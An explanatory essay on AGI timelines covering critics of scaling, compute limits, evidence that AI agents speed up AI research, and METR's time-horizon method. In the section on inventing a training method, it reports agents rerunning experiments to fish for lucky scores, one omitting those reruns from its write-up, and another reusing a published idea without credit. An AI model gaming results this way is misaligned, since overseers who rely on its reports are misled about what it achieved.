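Sutskever made a broader complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but goes on to have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. Models get even more practice than the first student. If he is right, poor generalisation explains why models fail to learn on the job, because a learner that generalised well could pick up a job from the little data that one job provides.

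The way companies improve benchmark scores gives this some support. In his December 2025 essay, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that companies had paid doctors, scientists and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers aimed at particular abilities. Millidge compares this to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. A model trained this way may score well on a medical test without being any better at unfamiliar work.

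Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report on his company. He expects more data and computing to bring further progress, but not leaps like those of the past decade without new research. One possible direction is better value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going, so that a model can learn before it sees the final result. According to StationLM's summary of the interview, he also doubts that the goal should be a system that already knows everything. An agent that learns new jobs as efficiently as a person might be worth more.

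Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which published no research in its first two years. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. The commentator Andrew Curran shared what he said was an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion. Investors' confidence is some evidence that Sutskever's ideas are worth pursuing, but it is not evidence that they work.

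Optimists reply that inefficient training matters less than it seems, because a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They argue that the finished model should be judged by how well it handles something new during a session, and that models have been improving by that measure.

### Models of the world

LeCun thinks that text contains too little information about the world for a system to learn from it how the world works. He also argues that a language model's small errors compound as it writes. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that would use a world model to predict the outcome of each action it might take, then plan by comparing those outcomes. The world model would predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel, because most visual detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. He left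 Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that works on such systems.

In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because no text explains this. Language models were answering questions of this kind correctly by the following year, so text evidently contains more about the physical world than he had thought.

His objection has held up better in robotics. Patel pointed out in December 2025 that people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control after very little training, so hardware is not what limits robots. Yet companies were still collecting data from a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. That may change soon. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to do simple physical tasks such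 as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, even though his median date for full automation is as late as 2040.

How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system could do every kind of intellectual work and still be very bad at physical tasks such as laundry. But Legg's test for minimal AGI includes visual reasoning, one of the two weaknesses he named, so he and LeCun may be worried about some of the same failures.

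### Karpathy's reversal

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said on Patel's podcast that AI agents were "slop" and would take about another decade to get right. StationLM's *AGI is still a decade away* (2025) lists continual learning among the abilities he thought the agents lacked. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

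In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin argues that no new mechanism caused this change. He knew of no progress in those months on continual learning, world models or the other supposed obstacles. Companies had used more data and computing power, and had concentrated their reinforcement learning on programming. Models made fewer mistakes at each step, until handing them a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself. To the people using the agents, this gradual improvement felt like a sudden jump.

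This is strong evidence against the view that agents needed continual learning before they could be useful programmers. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents, and the companies had put most of their effort into programming. Six months earlier, Wiblin (2026) had said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that if the new agents did prove able to work on their own, it would be because Anthropic had trained them specifically to do so. Skill at mathematics had not simply spread to other work, as many people had hoped in early 2025 that it would. That fits Patel's complaint that companies have to train in each skill separately.

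### The Epoch index and Claude Mythos

AI progress has sped up, though one might expect it to slow if models lacked some essential ability and were using up the gains available without it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without this kind of reasoning, it rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

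An index measures only what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found a speed-up in three: the index itself, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. All three rely heavily on checkable tasks in mathematics and programming. The paper found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts at each and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not directed their recent training at such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

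Whether the speed-up counts as a success for scaling is also debatable. Reasoning models came from training models to reason at length and then giving them time to do it, not from simply making earlier models larger, and a critic could fairly call that a new method. A supporter of scaling could reply that the companies developed it using ordinary language models, without adopting Sutton's or LeCun's alternatives. Wiblin's January account partly supports both sides. He says that the returns from scaling up any one thing have always diminished, but that so far the companies have always found something else to scale.

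The results of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, suggested that an older kind of scaling, larger pretraining runs, also still worked. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model made about six months' progress in three. Anthropic improved it further over the next two months, and the pace appeared to return to normal. Wiblin thinks this happened because Mythos was very large. It is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's earlier Opus models. If he is right, similar jumps should follow whenever a company can afford a much larger pretraining run. That would count against the idea that the age of scaling ended in 2025, but Wiblin acknowledges that the evidence for a return to trend was just two data points, two months apart.

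The return may not have lasted. Epoch extended the trend from models released up to June and projected a top score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The comparison is imperfect because the scale may have shifted. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in September and 169 by November. However, Patel reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier.

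A model can get the highest scores and still not be a satisfactory employee. Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff, according to a November report in its *Our latest work*.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning in unfamiliar settings

The critics' claims are mostly about learning, which an average of ordinary benchmarks measures only indirectly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests learning more directly. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. At launch, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%.

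By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Since the same model got both of Astra's scores, the 30-point difference must come largely from the scaffold. Perhaps the model could already solve the remaining environments and the standard scaffold got in its way, for example by making earlier observations hard to use. Or the adapted scaffold might have done some of the work, such as keeping track of what the model had already tried. In the first case, the standard score understates what the model can learn. In the second, the perfect score reflects the model and scaffold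 together, and the same scaffold would have to be tested on quite different problems to find out how general the ability is. Either way, it would have been a mistake to conclude from the 70.3% that the model lacked the ability to solve the rest, and some earlier failures blamed on models may have had similar causes.

The rise from under 1% in eight months counts against the strongest form of Sutskever's objection and supports the optimists' claim that learning within a session can improve a great deal without continual learning. But these environments are small, and a model can do well in them without remembering anything the following week. On 24 November, Patel still named the speed at which people master new video games as one of the main differences between people and AI. Commercial games are generally much longer than ARC-AGI-3's and far more visually complex. Erdil expects AI to be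 able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, in 2027. If it could do so with no more practice than a person needs, this objection would be very hard to maintain.

### How long computing can keep growing

Scaling has worked so far despite whatever models lack, but it can't continue at its recent pace indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Wiblin points out that the industry has expanded this fast partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers.

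This source of growth runs out. If AI used a quarter of the world's advanced chip production, taking over the other three quarters would allow only two more doublings, however much companies paid. After that, growth would have to come from better chips and new factories. Wiblin says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were in other parts of the supply chain: advanced packaging, which joins a chip's components together, and high-bandwidth memory.

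Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it uses computing power inefficiently. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning on a problem and then learn only whether its final answer was right, not where any mistake occurred. Toby Ord has estimated that this kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining. In January, Wiblin said there were not enough chips in the world to scale it up another thousandfold.

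Wiblin expects these limits to start slowing progress between 2028 and 2032. Money could also become scarce, since by then the next model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors would want strong evidence that it could replace human labour on a huge scale. Epoch AI was more optimistic. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, it examined the computing, power and data needed to keep up the current trend until 2030 and judged that the industry could probably overcome each bottleneck. However, its projections stop about halfway through Wiblin's period. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2032, he still thinks it almost certainly will eventually, with progress depending mainly on how fast people can build chip factories and improve chips.

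## The case that long-running agents reach AGI by doing AI research

Limits on chips would matter less if AI could discover better ways of using them. AI research could also produce the abilities that critics think current models lack. An agent that can't edit a video or pick up an office's habits might still be good enough at AI research to work out how to build a system that can do both. Under this argument, which changed Patel's forecast, long-running agents could lead to AGI without being general themselves.

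AI research suits agents better than most work. It happens almost entirely on computers, much of it is programming, and many experiments produce a number, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model does on a test. Wiblin describes AI companies as desperate to automate it, which is one reason they have put more effort into coding than into any other skill. Long runs matter because a research project takes days or weeks of trial and error, and an agent that can keep going needs less of a researcher's time.

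Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls the end of this route recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic says it has not reached this point. To get there, agents would have to write code, run experiments, choose which experiment to run next, and decide which problems are worth working on.

### Writing code

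By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

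METR researcher Kwa (2026) gives two reasons why counting lines of code could mislead. First, AI may write more lines for the same result. When METR let open-source developers use AI on some tasks but not others in early 2025, the ten who did both kinds probably wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on the AI tasks. Second, researchers may ask AI for code they would never have written by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues have redone a project's whole statistical method as a single sanity check.

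Success on hard problems is more informative than volume. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of its engineers' most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. However, another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. The engineers also chose the tasks, so part of the rise could come from people learning what to ask for.

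Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. When METR (2026) tried again, its sample probably left out many of the most enthusiastic AI users, because developers who expected large gains were reluctant to work without AI. It also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thought AI's effect on developers' speed had probably improved since the year before, but its evidence was weak.

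### Running experiments

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

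That gain came from a model only a few months newer, and it is on top of any gain from using Opus 4.6 over working without AI. But the pilot used a single task with an exact score, and it counted only the hours people worked, not the time they spent waiting for the AI or the computers.

Anthropic gives each of its new models a similar test without a human partner. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up 52-fold, but the comparison between models and with people is fair.

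In a longer project, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, but the computing cost only about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

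### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers call the skill of choosing well "taste". Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured one part of it on eight open-ended AI research problems. A model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Every model used the same coding agent, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of clock time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

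Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but the models' final scores showed no such acceleration.

Both trends can hold because the last improvements on a problem often come slowly. Suppose an expert spends the second half of the budget raising a score from 70 to 75. A model that reaches 75 at the halfway mark counts as twice as efficient as the expert, even if it finishes at 77. The final score matters most when the aim is to discover something new, and the efficiency figure when computing is scarce.

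Anthropic tested its models' research taste on its own researchers' work. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher took a detour that sent the work off course, showed models only what had happened up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was 51%.

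These cases favoured the models because Anthropic had picked ones where the researcher had erred. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. In a mix of the two kinds of decision, more than two-thirds would have to be detours before Mythos Preview beat the researcher most of the time. A model that beat the researcher much less often could still be a useful adviser, provided someone could tell which of its suggestions to take.

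### Setting directions

Deciding what to work on is harder still to measure, because the only standard is other people's judgment. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had strong preferences. Other researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 might be barely better than chance.

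The same weakness appears outside AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Anthropic replies that this may not matter much. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all of today's leading models, appear years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. A few people with good judgment could then direct an enormous amount of work.

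That is a good reply to someone who thinks improving known methods will eventually lead to AGI, but a poor one to Sutton or LeCun, who think AGI depends on one of the rare ideas. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce the judgment needed, and that a new architecture might be necessary. In that case, people would have to come up with the ideas, though agents could test them much faster.

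### Inventing a method from start to finish

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find a new idea and make it work. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips used for AI, and asked for a new way of training a model after pretraining. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. SDPO is closely related to the self-distillation that might help with continual learning, so inventing a method like it is close to the kind of discovery the indirect route needs.

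Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this small gain seemed to come from older methods that Sol had copied. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

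Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing a good idea was still difficult even when the idea was probably in the model's training data.

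The test is harsh in that it compares agents with a human success rather than a typical human attempt. Researchers publish the methods that worked, and most people who spent 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a new one would probably also fail. The test also covers only one paper, and Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, the misleading reports are a serious problem for this route to AGI, because if a person has to check every result, adding more agents mainly creates more checking work.

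### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had built its automated research intern, with the qualification that people direct the work. On 18 November, it published figures on its agents' performance inside the company, under the title *The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

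Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on what one expects of an intern. A person who finished fewer than half of their half-day assignments would need close supervision, but so do many interns, and an agent, unlike an intern, can be run as a hundred copies at once. By that standard the claim is reasonable, although OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result. The agents can be expensive to run. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing on them in a day, which would come to almost $6 million over a working year.

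OpenAI's goal for 2028, a fully automated researcher, is much more demanding. Such a system would have to choose its own research problems, which an intern can leave to someone else, and report failed experiments honestly.

### The bottleneck sum

Even a perfect AI programmer would speed up research only to a limited extent, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go on coding and 60 on everything else, such as reading, planning, discussing results and waiting for experiments. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so faster coding can make it at most 100/60 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

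Under Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes eight times as fast, the project goes 1.54 times as fast, which is already most of the gain possible from faster coding. To make the whole project ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of it. Anthropic has run into this limit. Once Claude began to write most of the code, people could not review it quickly enough, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

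The sum is based on researchers doing the same mixture of work as before, but in practice they use more code when it takes less time to write. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. A project with ten times as many experiments may produce a better result in the same number of hours, which the sum doesn't count.

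Kwa uses Anthropic's figures to show that the strict version can't be right. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, then cutting coding time to zero would double both the amount of research and the amount of code. But Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either the extra code has some value or researchers are producing a great deal of it for very little benefit.

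The Cobb-Douglas function, a common formula from economics, assumes that code can partly substitute for other work. It multiplies a researcher's output by *M* to the power *b*, where *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increases and *b* is the share of time that coding used to take. With *M* = 8 and *b* = 0.5, output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa tried versions in which code replaces other work more or less easily, and the result barely changed. After allowing for wordy and barely useful code, he estimates that coding agents multiply output by about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

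### Whether chips cap the gain

Researchers also need chips to run their experiments, and faster coding does not produce more chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that the speed of research is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing to the power 0.45. Kwa uses this to explain how researchers could get almost three times as much done while Anthropic reported an overall speed-up of less than two times. If computing stays the same, 2.83 times as much labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

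The table applies Greenblatt's formula to the two ways of counting a researcher's output. In every row, AI makes coding eight times as fast and has no effect on anything else.

| Share of time on coding | Mixture of work | Researcher's output | Overall speed with the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Stays fixed | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 40% | Adapts to cheap code | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
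| 50% | Stays fixed | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | Adapts to cheap code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Greenblatt's formula gives diminishing returns to extra labour but sets no limit on the speedup. A hundredfold increase in labour would make research 12.6 times as fast on the same chips. People who expect a limit think this is too generous, because at some point more thought cannot replace an experiment. If a method's value shows only in a large training run, a hundred brilliant agents still have to wait for the run to finish, and they may be competing with one another for the chips. If such waiting took up half of every project, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace.

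Their opponents reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. TasteVal provides some direct evidence, since reaching the same result with less computing has the same effect as having more chips. If Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage held for all of a company's experiments, it would produce a speed-up of about 1.45 times under Greenblatt's formula. But TasteVal's problems needed at most 40 chip-hours each, and lessons from small experiments do not always hold in large ones. When Fable 5 and Sol had 3,000 hours for SDPO's problem, they wasted some on repeat runs.

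The supply of chips is also growing. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up research about 1.6 times a year even without help from AI. If computing power rose eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast. A shortage of chips could therefore limit how much AI adds to progress without stopping progress. If growth in computing power slows around 2030, as Wiblin expects, progress will depend more on better ideas.

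### How fast Anthropic is moving

Company-wide evidence bears more directly on the argument, and the best of it comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

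The estimate is rough. Brinsa notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A slow period before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

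METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace would have reached 1.2 times its starting level without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. That is close to the 1.77 that Kwa calculated in July from lines of code, but the two figures use different starting periods, so the agreement may be partly luck.

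Staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If they were right, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would be almost four times as fast. METR's estimate is half that, so the staff were probably too optimistic, or chips and other bottlenecks slow research more than the formula assumes.

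Anthropic's estimate of how much AI multiplies the pace of its progress has risen over the year. In April, the company said the factor was well below 2. In August, it said publicly that the factor was still below 2, while in a private version of the same report it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the factor might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

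### When AI might take over the research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models how soon AI will automate AI development and how quickly progress will then accelerate. Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of the organisation's research notes, gives the simpler model's February 2026 prediction that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Anthropic's code output per person more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so a version fitted to newer data might well give an earlier date.

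If AI did 99% of the work instantly, research labour would become up to 100 times as productive, according to the bottleneck sum. Under Greenblatt's formula, research as a whole would then go at most 12.6 times as fast until companies got more chips. Wiblin thinks the last few per cent could take much longer to automate than the rest, because some messy, long-running parts of the job might lag behind software engineering by many years. As agents take over coding, it also makes up less of what staff at AI companies do.

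Whether the speed-up leads to AGI depends partly on whether faster research produces further speed-ups. If continual learning needed ten years of research at the old pace, the upper end of Patel's earlier guess, a company working twice as fast would take five. If the pace then kept doubling every year, the same research would take a little over two years. METR's assessment is evidence for one doubling in about a year, on well-specified tasks. Continual learning may not be well specified, and an agent that repeats training runs until it gets a lucky score could report success throughout those two years without solving the problem.

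## How long a task current models can finish

Sequoia Capital starts from METR's time horizon to predict when AI could finish year-long and century-long tasks, and several well-known forecasts of automated AI research use the same measurements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart of these horizons with helping to prompt calls for an AI slowdown, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The chart relies on surprisingly little data, especially about the longest tasks.

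### From timed experts to a horizon

To measure how long a task is, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and the same program scores both. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.

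Suppose four engineers try a task. One gives up, and the others finish in one, two and four hours. Multiplying the three times gives 8, and the cube root of 8 is 2, so the task length is two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest time has more influence on it. For 29% of its tasks, METR could not get enough valid times from people and used an expert's figure instead.

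METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated and for signs that it had too few tokens. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model, and METR doesn't test every model. In August 2026, it still hadn't published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

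Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task of length *t*, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when the agent succeeds half the time. A higher α means a stronger agent, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. METR finds the α and β that best match the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. The 50% horizon is the task length that makes the right side zero, which is 2 to the power α/β.

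For an agent with α = 1.4 and β = 0.7, and *t* in hours, the curve gives these success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it still completes a third of eight-hour tasks and a fifth of 16-hour ones. An agent with the same β and twice the horizon would have the same success rates on tasks twice as long.

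### Two versions of the task suite

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method in March 2025. The original suite had 170 tasks, taken from two existing collections and a new set of 66 short tasks. The paper puts o3's horizon at around 110 minutes. GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

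The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues, who already suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. They thought models had improved mainly by becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. They expected that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

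In early 2026, METR replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. The removed and revised tasks had mostly been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. These are the 50% horizons of five models on both suites, in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval for 1.1 |
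|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's time horizon rose from a little over two hours to more than three and a half, although the model hadn't changed. METR had changed both its test tasks and the software it uses to run them. The new software affected some results. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, but METR thinks the change of tasks mattered more overall.

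The recent trend also became steeper, because estimates for old models had mostly gone down and those for new models had gone up. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old. Forecasts based on the post-2024 figure therefore depend on a small number of models and on METR's choice of tasks.

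Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution about the early part of the trend. In METR's formula, each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with the time people needed. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

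This makes the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looks, since the two models are on opposite sides of the flat stretch. The flat stretch does not explain the growth since then, because the leading models from o3 onwards all have horizons well above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

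### Why the old suite stopped working above 16 hours

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who was by then working at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. But she warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

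The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-fold increase would take 13 months, so the measurement could not distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model about a year ahead of it.

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Its suite was running out of tasks that the best models mostly fail. The suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. If a stronger model completed nearly all of them, METR would know that the model's horizon was long but might not be able to tell whether it was 30 hours or 100.

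With so few long tasks, each one has a large effect on the horizon. On the example curve above, raising the success rate on long tasks from 50% to 55%, or roughly one more success in 19 tasks, makes the horizon more than a fifth longer, and a single badly designed task could cause that change. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

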